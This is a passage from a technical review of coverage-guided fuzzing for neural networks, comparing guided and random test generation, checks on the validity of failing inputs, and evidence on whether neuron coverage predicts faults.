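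The more recent human studies are smaller. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) collected 20 usable survey responses about ImageNet pictures. Judges recognized the original class in 79% of cases for the new tool, HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. HyNeA's developers ran the comparison, and GIFTbench contributed only four images. Agreement between judges was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people often disagreed about what the pictures showed. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 failing digits, or 44%. Keeping the generator closer to typical images raised the share to 80%.

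These generators mostly create new pictures, so their rates don't apply directly to a fuzzer that adds fog or noise to real photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz are closer comparisons.

### Why failures contain more bad images than the whole run

*DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that alters photographs with a language model and a diffusion model, did much better, with people recognising the original class in 299 of 300 images. But the sample came from all the generated images, and those that no longer show the original class are more common among the ones an oracle flags as failures.

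Suppose a fuzzer generates 10,000 images and 100 of them change class. If the network classifies those 100 correctly, the oracle reports them all as failures. If the network also misclassifies 1% of the other 9,900, that adds 99 real mistakes. About half of the 199 reported failures are then false alarms, although 99% of the images kept their class. A better network makes fewer real mistakes, so false alarms make up a larger share of its reported failures. Riccio and Tonella mention a consistent result from their earlier work, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was of higher quality.

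### Automatic checks on validity

A program can filter the images before people see them. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that learn to compress and rebuild the training images, then reject any new image that they rebuild badly. The filters' decisions matched those of the human judges 78% of the time on average. The filters rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's digits, mostly because the backgrounds were no longer pure black, although people could still read most of the digits. On ImageNet, the filters accepted every image, including the four Sinvad pictures that people rejected. Neither filter checks whether an image's class has changed.

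*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) compares each image with its seed instead. It runs both through VGG-19, an existing image classifier, and keeps the new image if the cosine similarity between their internal features is above 0.9. This reflects what the images show better than a pixel comparison does, but it depends on how well another network represents them. If VGG-19 misreads an image that the network under test also gets wrong, the similarity may fall below 0.9, and the fuzzer would then discard a real mistake.

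### Counting distinct faults

In ordinary software, two crashes usually share a fault if one repair stops both. A network has no single faulty line to repair, so any count of its faults is an estimate. DeepTest reports 6,339 unique failures, but they come from only 22 pairings of a network with a type of change (counting all guided combinations of changes as one type). One network, tested on foggy images, produced 4,112 of them, which could reflect one weakness or several.

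A tester can reduce a long list of failures in four steps:

1. For each initial seed, keep one failure per wrong answer.
2. Undo the mutations one at a time and keep only those that the failure needs.
3. Group the remaining failures by correct class, wrong answer and necessary mutation.
4. Look at a few images from each group, guess the cause, and test the guess on new seeds.

Suppose 3,000 failing pictures of traffic signs come from 40 seeds and fall into six groups, the largest being stop signs in fog that the network classifies as speed limit signs. If fog has the same effect on stop signs outside the group, a common cause is likely. If it affects only signs photographed from the side, the group may need splitting. Reporting the numbers of failures, seeds and groups together is more informative than reporting any one of them.

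Step 4 doesn't need many images. Riccio and Tonella cite a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people looking for a common cause did no worse with sets of 5 similar images than with sets of 10 to 15. Grouping by exact activation pattern is less useful, because nearly every input produces a different one. Clusters of similar activations or critical decision paths can suggest groups, but the tester still has to check them in the same way.

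### Checklist for accepting a failing input

- The saved file reproduces the failure when the tester runs it through the real network.
- The seed's correct answer is known, and the network gave that answer for the seed.
- At least two people, without seeing the seed or the network's answer, independently assign the input to the seed's class. For a numerical error, it is enough that the system could receive the input.
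- The change could occur in the conditions the test is meant to cover.
- For a disagreement between networks, someone has established which one is wrong.
- For a numerical output such as a steering angle, the error is large enough to matter in use.
- The input doesn't belong to a group that the tester has already recorded as a finding.

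## Comparing guided fuzzing with random input generation

Gradient search reached pattern 101 of the three-neuron network in seven steps. The pattern covers 0.0001 of the square, so a tester who draws inputs uniformly at random needs 1/0.0001 = 10,000 tries on average to hit it. Most fuzzers mutate inputs at random rather than follow a gradient, and use coverage only to decide which inputs to keep.

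Now suppose the fuzzer keeps an input when h₂ is off and h₁ is above 0.9. These inputs form a triangle of area 0.0025 that contains the whole region of pattern 101. Random draws take 400 tries on average to hit this triangle. Suppose also that mutants of the kept input are distributed uniformly over the triangle. Pattern 101 fills 0.0001/0.0025 = 4% of the triangle, so the fuzzer needs about 25 more tries on average. The total is 425 tries, about 24 times fewer than the 10,000 needed by random generation.

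The assumption that mutants stay in the triangle is optimistic, because added noise would often push an input out of it. If half the mutants land outside it, the second stage takes 50 tries instead of 25, which hardly matters. If mutants land anywhere in the square, keeping the input doesn't help.

The gain also depends on where the coverage criterion sets its cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8 for h₁ instead of 0.9, the two stages take 100 tries each, or 200 in total. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero gives no gain here, because h₁ is on in half the square and one of the first few draws covers it. A later input close to the corner then adds no coverage, so the fuzzer does not keep it, and the average goes back to 10,000 tries.

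A criterion that keeps too many inputs can also cancel the gain. Suppose the corpus holds 384 seeds, only one of which lies in the triangle, and the fuzzer chooses among them with equal probability. If mutants of the other seeds never reach pattern 101, the second stage takes 25 × 384 = 9,600 tries, and the total is again 10,000.

### What a fair comparison requires

The result also depends on whether the unguided fuzzer builds on its earlier mutants. If it always returns to the seed (0.3, 0.6) and changes each coordinate by at most 0.1, it cannot reach pattern 101, which requires x₁ to be above 0.98. If it mutates its earlier mutants instead, it could reach the pattern in seven or more mutations. Comparing a guided fuzzer with one that always returns to the seed would therefore overstate the benefit of coverage guidance, because part of the benefit comes from building on earlier mutants.

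The guided and unguided runs need the same network, initial seeds, mutations, oracle and limits on how much an input can change, so that they differ only in how they choose which inputs to build on. The unguided run should keep about as many mutants as the guided one, but choose them at random.

A guided fuzzer can find more failures than an unguided one from the same number of inputs but fewer in the same amount of time. Suppose a guided fuzzer tests 100 images per second and 3% of them fail, while an unguided one tests 250 per second and 2% fail. After 10,000 images each, the guided fuzzer has found 300 failures and the unguided one 200. After 100 seconds each, the guided fuzzer has still found 300, but the unguided one has found 500. A tester should report both comparisons, because the first shows whether coverage improves the choice of inputs and the second shows whether that improvement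 is worth the time spent measuring coverage.

Single runs are unreliable for comparing the two methods because random search depends heavily on luck. With uniform draws, about one run in twenty would find pattern 101 within 510 tries, and one in twenty would still not have found it after almost 30,000. The tester therefore needs to repeat both methods with different random seeds and test whether the difference in their results could be due to chance.

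A common choice is the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every guided run with every unguided one. Suppose five guided runs find 28, 30, 31, 33 and 35 failures, and five unguided runs find 22, 24, 25, 27 and 29. The guided run finds more failures in 24 of the 25 pairings. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time. With only three runs of each, even the most lopsided result possible would occur 10% of the time, so the test could never reach the usual 5% level. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) used this test on ordinary Java software, with five repetitions of three-hour runs, but studies of neural networks have mostly been less careful.

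### TensorFuzz against random search

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments. One used the digit classifier with the badly written error formula, which can return a non-number. The trained network was 98% accurate, and no image in the MNIST dataset triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found an image that triggered it in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

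Ten successes against none are very unlikely to be due to chance. Random search found no failures in a million samples, which suggests it would find fewer than about three per million. But the size of the fuzzer's advantage is unclear, because Odena and Goodfellow describe it as quick without stating how many inputs it tested. They also don't say whether random search could build on its own mutants. If it couldn't, some of TensorFuzz's advantage came from accumulating changes.

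Coverage could plausibly help with this fault because the unsafe formula probably fails only when the class scores are extreme. If the fuzzer measured coverage from the logits, as TensorFuzz often does, it would keep images whose scores were far from any seen before, and some of those would be closer to the failure. Coverage would then register progress much as the 0.9 cut-off does in the three-neuron network.

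The next experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz mutated test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.4, and measured coverage only in the 32-bit network. It found a disagreement for about 70% of the seed images, while random search found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations.

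This comparison is better controlled because the number of mutations was equal. However, Odena and Goodfellow plot ten fuzzing runs, so the 70% may represent only seven successes. A difference of seven out of ten against none out of ten would still be unlikely by chance (about 0.3%). The stated budget is in mutations, not time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after accounting for the time spent measuring coverage.

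The last experiment used a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language network, trained to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. TensorFuzz changed the prompt and measured coverage from the network's internal state after the network read it. Odena and Goodfellow searched for prompts that made the network repeat a word too often or produce any of ten listed words. TensorFuzz and random search ran for 24 hours each. Both made the network repeat words, but TensorFuzz got it to produce six of the listed words and random search only one.

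Of the three tests, this one compares running time most fairly, since both methods had 24 hours and TensorFuzz had to measure coverage within that time. It is also the weakest statistically because each method ran only once. The ten words can't be treated as ten repetitions, because a single productive group of prompts could lead to several of them. Random search can find failures as common as the repeated words, so guidance doesn't change whether the tester discovers them, although it might change how soon.

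### DeepHunter with and without coverage feedback

The first DeepHunter experiments had no unguided run. In 2018, Xie and colleagues compared the coverage of the generated images with that of the initial seeds, and found that average k-multisection coverage rose from 28.8% to 75.8% over seven networks. All the increases were statistically significant. But k-multisection coverage can't fall when a tester adds images, so random mutation would also have raised it. The experiments therefore don't show that the feedback was responsible for the increase.

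A later paper filled this gap. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4 for 2,000 iterations with different criteria and once with coverage feedback switched off. Every run started from 500 correctly classified digits:

| Feedback | Failures |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2,032 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,858 |
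| Boundary coverage | 1,743 |
| K-multisection coverage | 1,124 |
| None | 390 |

Guided fuzzing found between 2.9 and 5.4 times as many failures as unguided fuzzing. How the fuzzer chose its next seed also made a large difference. With neuron coverage on throughout, DeepHunter's usual rule, which favours rarely used seeds, found 2,096 failures, and uniform random choice found 2,030. Rules based on TensorFuzz and DeepTest, which favour recent seeds, found 680 and 677. With those two rules, coverage feedback led to about 1.7 times as many failures as no feedback.

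When the guide was k-multisection coverage, the unguided run reached higher coverage than runs that used the TensorFuzz and DeepTest rules, which Xie and colleagues call surprising. This is probably because the guided runs kept returning to a few recent images, while the unguided run spread its mutations more widely. In the main DeepHunter paper, Xie and colleagues likewise conclude that seed diversity generally matters more than recency, both for raising coverage and for finding defects.

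The 2019 comparison appears to use a single run per setting, and it counts failing images without grouping similar ones. An iteration took 0.24 seconds on average, but Xie and colleagues don't compare the time taken with and without coverage.

The choice of LeNet-4 also makes neuron coverage look more effective than it was overall. In the 2018 experiments, neuron coverage led to 4,700 failures on LeNet-4, more than any other criterion. Over all seven networks, though, it led to only 19,500, while the other five criteria each led to between 34,600 and 54,200, so a result from one digit classifier is a poor basis for choosing a criterion for other networks.

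### Five fuzzers' feedback against random choice

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers' feedback with random choice under closely matched conditions. The tests used neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network turns an image into symbols and a separate program reasons about them. For example, the network might read the digits in a handwritten sum and the program might calculate the answer. A small change to one handwritten digit can alter the symbol and therefore the result.

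All the methods used the same 20 correctly handled inputs for each system, the same mutations and the same checks that the right answer had not changed. In each round, the search mutated a group of inputs and chose eight of the results to mutate next. It continued until it had tested 256 mutants per initial input. The methods differed only in how they chose the eight. Random choice is a good baseline because it could build on earlier mutants, as the guided methods could.

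The comparison covers four tasks and nine pairings of a task with a system. The tasks are answering questions about coloured shapes, solving Sudoku, calculating handwritten formulas and following commands about objects. NSGen and CriticalFuzz are newer fuzzers, which use information about the meaning of neurons and about critical neurons. RCW is Wen and colleagues' own method, which combines five signals. The table gives the percentage of tested mutants that failed:

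| Task and system | Random | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | DLFuzz | NSGen | CriticalFuzz | RCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, ISED | 1.13 | 0.18 | 1.91 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 13.83 |
| Shapes, DOLPHIN | 2.11 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 1.33 | 14.91 |
| Sudoku, ISED | 6.65 | 4.69 | 5.72 | 5.14 | 3.95 | 4.49 | 16.06 |
| Sudoku, DOLPHIN | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.76 |
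| Sudoku, NASR | 9.60 | 9.96 | 9.08 | 10.31 | 10.02 | 9.59 | 23.60 |
| Formulas, ISED | 0.62 | 3.30 | 7.23 | 8.12 | 0.80 | 2.93 | 9.68 |
| Formulas, DOLPHIN | 2.58 | 3.67 | 9.30 | 10.20 | 12.32 | 3.67 | 24.72 |
| Formulas, NASR | 3.27 | 4.77 | 14.88 | 10.00 | 18.09 | 5.96 | 26.65 |
| Commands, NeSyCoCo | 1.07 | 0.74 | 4.84 | 3.89 | 2.25 | 5.57 | 10.28 |
| Average | 3.16 | 3.18 | 6.06 | 5.61 | 5.38 | 3.74 | 16.17 |

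On average, DeepHunter's feedback was no better than random choice, while TensorFuzz's produced almost twice as many failures as random choice. The results varied widely between tasks. TensorFuzz's feedback beat random choice in all three formula pairings, by a factor of at least 3.6, but did worse in all three Sudoku pairings. DeepHunter's feedback also beat random choice on formulas but did worse in five of the six other pairings.

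These figures apply to the fuzzers' feedback rules, not the complete tools. Wen and colleagues placed each rule inside their own search, which replaced, for example, DeepHunter's seed selection. Their search needs no gradients, whereas the original DLFuzz follows gradients to change images.

The results on Sudoku with DOLPHIN also look odd, because none of the five adapted fuzzers found a failure in about 51,200 tries, while random choice found about 700. A problem in adapting the fuzzers to this system seems at least as likely as five different rules all steering away from every failure. Leaving out this pairing raises TensorFuzz's average to 6.8% and the random average to 3.4%, so the overall conclusion stays the same.

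Wen and colleagues report ten repetitions with different random seeds. For each of the five adapted fuzzers, the total number of failures and both counts of distinct failures end in zero. RCW's totals don't have this pattern. Ten independent repetitions would be very unlikely to produce 15 such numbers by chance. Perhaps all ten repetitions gave identical results, or someone multiplied the counts from one run by ten. Either way, the averages for these five fuzzers may carry no more information than a single run.

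Counting distinct failures narrows some of the gaps. TensorFuzz's feedback produced 27,940 failures, 90% more than DeepHunter's 14,670. If failures with the same initial input and the same wrong answer count only once, the totals are 5,610 and 5,300, only 6% apart. Wen and colleagues don't give this count for random choice, so TensorFuzz's advantage over random choice could also be much smaller in distinct failures.

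Wen and colleagues also measured time. Random choice took 0.71 times as long as RCW, DeepHunter's feedback 1.09 times and TensorFuzz's 1.11 times. Random choice found failures per second at 0.20 times RCW's rate, DeepHunter's feedback at 0.17 times and TensorFuzz's at 0.45 times. So although DeepHunter's feedback matched random choice for an equal number of inputs, it found fewer failures in equal time. TensorFuzz's feedback still found more than random choice, but its figure is hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues used a geometric mean over the nine pairings, which would be zero if it included the pairing with no failures, so they must have adjusted or left out that pairing.

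Random choice found a first failure fastest, taking about a third less time than TensorFuzz's feedback. Both needed almost the same number of inputs, so the time spent measuring coverage brought no benefit at that stage.

### Separating coverage from other guidance

RCW's average of 16.17% is about five times that of random choice, but coverage explains little of this. RCW and the simpler methods that Wen and colleagues tested combine five signals:

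- boundary pressure, which is higher when a wrong answer's score is closer to the right answer's or above it;
- grounding uncertainty, which measures how unsure the network is about the symbols it has read;
- representation drift, which measures how far the activations have moved from those of the initial input;
- constraint violation, which measures how badly the symbols break the rules of the task;
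- archive novelty, which measures how far the activations are from any the search has stored.

Archive novelty is the only one that works like a coverage criterion, because it compares each input with earlier tests. It is very close to TensorFuzz's nearest-neighbour distance. Boundary pressure needs only the output scores and the correct answer:

b = (highest score of any wrong answer) − (score of the correct answer)

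Suppose the correct answer, "square", scores 2.0 and "circle" scores 1.6, so b = −0.4. A mutant that scores 1.9 for "square" and 1.85 for "circle" has b = −0.05. The search ranks this mutant higher because another small change could produce a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues tried each signal by itself, then removed each in turn from a combination with fixed weights. The averages over the nine pairings are:

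| Signal | Failures using only this signal | Failures using the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary pressure | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Representation drift | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| Grounding uncertainty | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| Archive novelty | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| Constraint violation | 4.5% | 14.0% |

Novelty alone produced roughly twice the failure rate of random choice and beat it in eight of the nine pairings. This is decent evidence that activation coverage can help when a fuzzer has no other signal. But removing novelty from the combination lowered the rate only from 13.9% to 13.8%. A large drop was unlikely because novelty had just a tenth of the total weight, but there is no sign that it added much to the other four signals.

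Boundary pressure alone did better than the fixed combination of all five signals, and only one percentage point worse than RCW. Its advantage is that it measures how close the system is to giving a wrong answer, whereas new internal activity may be unrelated to the failure. But following one signal may lead the search to the same weakness repeatedly, and Wen and colleagues don't report how many distinct failures boundary pressure found alone.

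The value of coverage is hard to judge in fuzzers that combine it with another signal. For example, the fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* rewards a seed ten times as much for a failure as for new coverage, so comparing it with random search would measure the combined effect of both rewards. A tester could isolate the effect of coverage by comparing the original fuzzer with a version that gives no reward for new coverage and keeps only inputs that fail.

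### Random sampling from a well-designed generator

In ordinary software, the benefit of coverage guidance depends heavily on how good the random inputs are. Vikram tested seven Java libraries, including a JavaScript interpreter and a file compressor, using programs called generators that build random inputs in the right format. People wrote some of the generators, and an AI coding agent wrote the others after reading each library's source code. Vikram ran each generator for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours with plain random sampling.

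With the human-written generators, guided fuzzing covered 40% more branches on average than random generation, and the increase was statistically significant for all seven libraries. With the agent-written generators, the average difference was between −0.1% and +2.0%, depending on how the agent had worked, and none of the differences was significant.

The 40% average comes mostly from one library, a file compressor. Its human-written generator produced random bytes, and guidance raised coverage by 229% because it helped the fuzzer discover the file format. The average gain for the other six libraries was about 8.5%. The agent's generator for the compressor already wrote the correct file header and internal tables, so the fuzzer had little of the format left to discover.

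Guidance may also fail for reasons other than a good generator. For BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java code, the agent's generators covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written one because many of their inputs failed early checks. This left plenty of room for improvement, but guidance still brought no significant gain. The mutations may have been too disruptive, since changing one early random choice can restructure the rest of a generated input.

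The agents could also see coverage results from short test runs while writing the generators, so coverage could have influenced the inputs before the main run, though not during it. The study measured branch coverage rather than bugs, so it doesn't show whether the two sampling methods would find the same faults.

For a neural network, the closest equivalent of a good generator is a varied set of real images combined with realistic changes, such as fog of different densities. Random sampling from these may already cover the conditions that matter. Networks also have no early check that rejects malformed input, so guidance can't help in the way it did with the file compressor. A good set of seeds and mutations may therefore reduce the value of coverage guidance for networks too, but Vikram's results don't test this.

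### When random generation is enough

The simplest way to decide is to start with a random run and look at its failure rate. If a fraction p of random mutants fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a random image triggers a failure with probability p = 0.001, a run of 3,000 images has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This takes under eight seconds at 400 images per second, a rate the batched fuzzer exceeded on all three of its image datasets. At the same speed, finding a one-in-a-million failure takes about 42 minutes on average, and finding a one-in-a-billion failure takes about 29 days. Guidance therefore becomes worthwhile at a failure rate somewhere between these two, or at a higher rate if the network is slow.

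Random generation is usually enough to show that a network has a common weakness, find a first failure quickly, or estimate how often a particular kind of change causes errors. It is better than guided fuzzing for such estimates because a guided fuzzer spends more time on some inputs than others, so its failure rate doesn't represent the conditions that the tester sampled from.

If a long random run finds no failures, the tester can use the number of tries to put an upper limit on the failure rate. After 100,000 independent tries with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100,000 such inputs fail. The run may also find nothing because the mutations cannot reach the failure, however long the run lasts, just as small changes to (0.3, 0.6) never reach pattern 101. Before adding coverage, the tester can check for this with little extra work by letting the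 unguided fuzzer build on its own mutants.

Guidance is most useful for rare failures that the search can approach in stages. If the tester knows the correct answer and can see the output scores, boundary pressure is the best-supported signal to try first. Coverage is a better choice when no score indicates how close the failure is, or when the tester wants to find unfamiliar behaviour rather than more errors of a known kind. Nearest-neighbour distance has better support than neuron coverage for this purpose, though its advantage over random choice disappeared on Sudoku. A short trial of both methods on the actual network, with equal time and at least four runs each, is a safer guide than the averages from any of these studies.

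## Whether higher coverage finds more faults and yields a better network

Fuzzers for neural networks borrow an assumption from ordinary software testing. A test can't reveal a bug in code it never runs, so tests that run more of the code may find more bugs. Similarly, a neuron that stays off passes nothing on, so a badly trained weight on its output does no harm until some input turns the neuron on. But a network's mistakes rarely come from one weight, and it can misclassify a picture using only neurons that ordinary pictures often turn on.

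Early support for the assumption came from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues found that adding these failing inputs to a test set raised coverage under most of the DeepGauge criteria. Guided fuzzing relies on the converse, that inputs chosen because they raise coverage will tend to fail, which this result doesn't establish.

Other researchers soon questioned the link. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues published *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, and Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In 2020 Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coverage and network quality.

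### Coverage and faults in 2,095 test sets

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. Four of the networks classify digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car. They generated the images with two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes an image in the direction that increases the network's error, while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that alters the network's answer.

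Ordinary attacks hardly affect neuron coverage, so Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that rewards even activity within each layer. For CW, the search then minimises

c × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × Σ D(activations of a layer, equal activations)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how unevenly a layer's activity is spread. If one neuron supplies 70% of a layer's total activation and three others supply 10% each, D is 0.45. If the first supplies 40% and the others 20% each, D falls to 0.05. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000, and larger values favor even activity more strongly.

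For each network, attack and coverage threshold, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated the correlation between a test set's neuron coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network. Of the 64 results, 33 were negative and only two were both positive and strong (0.7 or more). These two came from the same digit network and the same attack at neighbouring thresholds, so they amount to little more than one result. With a threshold of 0.2, the correlations were:

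| Network | Task | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | Digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | Digits | Not given | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | Digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | Small photographs | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | Small photographs | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| Dave2 | Steering | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Dave2-N | Steering | Not given | −0.10 |

ResNet56 is a partial exception, with moderate positive correlations for both attacks. DenseNet121 classifies the same photographs but shows no such pattern, so a tester can't assume that a correlation found in one network will hold in another.

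The negative correlations partly result from the experiment's design. The attacks succeeded on an average of 65% of images with λ at 0, 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. Both attacks already follow gradients towards a wrong answer, and the extra term pulls them in another direction. The experiment shows that adding coverage to a directed attack tends to make it less successful, much as DeepXplore's neuron term reduced the number of disagreements it found. Coverage could still help a fuzzer that mutates at random, because it doesn't follow a gradient.

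The extra term also didn't always raise coverage. On Dave2, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 16% lower on average than for the original images, perhaps because the term pulls the strongest activations down towards the average. The correlations for Dave2 are therefore weak evidence about what happens when coverage rises a lot.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found two other problems with pursuing coverage. Using automatic measures of realism, they found a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images in only 1 of 64 results, while 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images. Only 3 of 64 results strongly linked higher coverage to a more even spread of predicted classes, while 21 linked it to a less even spread. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage can push images towards those classes. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal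 of test generation, though they don't conclude that it is useless. They also point out that research on ordinary software has found a similar lack of correlation between code coverage and defect detection.

### Unusual inputs raise coverage whether or not they fail

Studies that use adversarial examples share a confound. An adversarial image makes the network fail, but it also contains a disturbance that training images lack, and that disturbance alone may raise coverage.

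Suppose 100 ordinary images give 40% coverage and include 5 mistakes. An adversarial version of the set gives 56% coverage and 90 mistakes, while random noise of the same strength gives 55% coverage and only 6 mistakes. The noisy set shows that nearly all the extra coverage comes from disturbing the images rather than from making the network fail. Without that comparison, coverage would look like an excellent sign of faults. The noisy CIFAR-10 copies raised k-multisection coverage far more than new photographs did, which suggests that this effect can be large.

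Changing the size of a test set causes a similar problem, because a larger set usually has higher coverage and contains more mistakes. A tester can avoid both problems by comparing sets of equal size whose images differ from their seeds by about the same amount. If sets with higher coverage still contain more mistakes, coverage is a useful signal for that network and those mutations.

Another approach plants faults in the network instead of disturbing the images. The tester makes many damaged copies of the network and counts how many a test set exposes, which gives a mutation score. (The mutations here are changes to the network, not to a seed.) Vekariya and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that class dispersion and other measures based on a network's final internal values can approximate this score. This is more encouraging than the results for neuron coverage, but the evidence concerns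 judging a finished test set, and a measure that does this well may not guide a search well. Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes a network learns in training.

### What neural coverage answers

Yuan and colleagues accept that neuron coverage is a poor guide and blame this on treating each neuron separately. They trained a digit classifier with only two neurons in its last hidden layer and plotted both outputs for each image. Images of the digit 1 alone brought neuron coverage of this layer to 100%, so images of the other nine digits could not raise it. Rotating the outputs for another digit by 90 degrees would also leave coverage unchanged under the neuron-by-neuron criteria, although the layer would be behaving very differently.

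Yuan and colleagues propose a criterion, NLC, that avoids these two problems by measuring how widely a layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. They report that NLC correlates with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors, and that fuzzing with NLC finds varied, natural-looking failures.

Kim and colleagues dispute part of this evidence. To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets in advance by their own judgment of diversity, and expected a good criterion to reproduce that ranking. Kim and colleagues object that coverage and diversity are different, so the ranking isn't a reliable standard. Matching it also wouldn't show that a criterion finds faults. They do agree that NLC can be useful for guiding automatic test generation, with the reservation that it depends on the order of the tests.

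### Fault counts for twelve criteria

In 2024, Huang, Sun and colleagues tested their own method, NSGen, against twelve coverage criteria in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*. They used all twelve pairings of three network designs and four image sets. Each campaign started from 1,000 random test images and ran for 10,000 iterations or six hours, and they averaged the results of five campaigns.

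The criteria include causality-aware coverage, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses statistical independence tests to look for causal relations along the connections between neurons. Like NLC, it addresses the objection that neurons don't work separately.

Huang and colleagues also ran a second comparison in which every criterion had to produce 1,000 inputs. The results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 show why this matters:

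| Criterion | Failures / inputs kept, full campaign | Failure rate | Failures in 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3,012 / 3,591 | 83.9% | 723 |
| K-multisection | 7,369 / 10,000 | 73.7% | 551 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9,320 / 9,999 | 93.2% | 798 |
| Causality-aware | 1,587 / 2,611 | 60.8% | 557 |
| NLC | 7,505 / 10,000 | 75.1% | 523 |
| NSGen | 9,653 / 9,999 | 96.5% | 945 |

In the full campaign, NLC found about two and a half times as many failures as neuron coverage. But neuron coverage soon reaches its maximum and stops accepting inputs, while NLC has no maximum. With 1,000 inputs each, NLC found fewer failures than neuron coverage in all twelve pairings. NLC therefore overcomes the objection that neuron coverage reaches its maximum too early, but this comparison gives no evidence that it selects failing inputs better.

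Causality-aware coverage also found fewer failures than neuron coverage in all ten pairings that had a result for 1,000 inputs. In most full campaigns, it was too slow or too demanding to produce many inputs. These results are weak evidence against the method, because Huang and colleagues had to write their own version of it.

The nearest-neighbour criterion from TensorFuzz, a 2018 method, found more failures than NLC in all nine full campaigns outside CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it kept so few inputs that it found only 25 to 106 failures per campaign, while NLC found more than 5,000. The distance threshold was probably too large there.

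All these counts warrant caution. The comparison has no run without coverage guidance, so it can rank the criteria but can't show that any of them helps. Top-k pattern coverage kept only one input in most campaigns, although Yuan and colleagues found that it treated every image as new, so at least one of the adapted criteria may not have worked as intended. Mutations could change a pixel by up to 102 out of 255, and one kind redrew the photograph in another artistic style. People didn't check how many of the failing images still showed their original subject.

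### Guidance from descriptions of neurons

NSGen starts from the complaint that existing criteria can reward new activity in neurons that respond to the same thing. If two neurons both detect beaks, switching from one to the other changes the activation pattern but may not change how the network reaches its answer. NSGen therefore compares what the neurons respond to:

1. For each neuron, it finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most and uses a language model to write a short description of what the active regions have in common, such as "beak" or "stripes".
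2. For a seed and its mutated version, it finds the neuron that contributes most to the answer in each of several layers.
3. It puts the descriptions into a sentence of the form "a photo of [predicted class] with [descriptions]".
4. It converts both sentences into vectors with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.
5. It keeps the mutated image if the cosine similarity between the vectors is below a threshold, such as 0.71 for CIFAR-100.

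In one example, the network recognised a bulbul, a kind of bird, through neurons described as "stick", "eye", "beak" and "head and stripes". After the image was blurred, the descriptions included "tail, stripes" and "black-and-white stripes", and the network classified the image as an indri, a black-and-white lemur. A tester can infer a possible cause of the failure from these descriptions, but not from a list of neuron numbers. Nine students with a background in computer vision rated 100 of the descriptions, giving an average score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (accurate).

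NSGen found between 21.4% and 61.2% more failures than NLC, but the third step makes the result hard to interpret. The sentence includes the network's predicted class, so if a mutation changes the prediction from "bulbul" to "indri", the sentence changes too. This lowers the similarity and makes NSGen more likely to keep the image. The guidance therefore directly rewards a change in the prediction, as well as a change in the neurons behind it.

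A variant that Huang and colleagues tested supports this explanation. It included the descriptions of all the neurons in the chosen layers, so this part of the sentence was presumably the same for every image and only the predicted class could differ. The variant kept few images, but nearly all of them were failures (1,000 of 1,008 on CIFAR-100 and 948 of 955 on ImageNet).

Another variant compared the sets of important neurons without turning them into text, which appears to remove the predicted class as well. Its results were close to those of NLC:

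| Network and images | NSGen | Important neurons without text | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 9,815 | 6,925 | 6,651 |
| MobileNet, flowers | 8,695 | 5,920 | 6,031 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8,393 | 4,923 | 5,344 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 9,653 | 7,345 | 7,505 |

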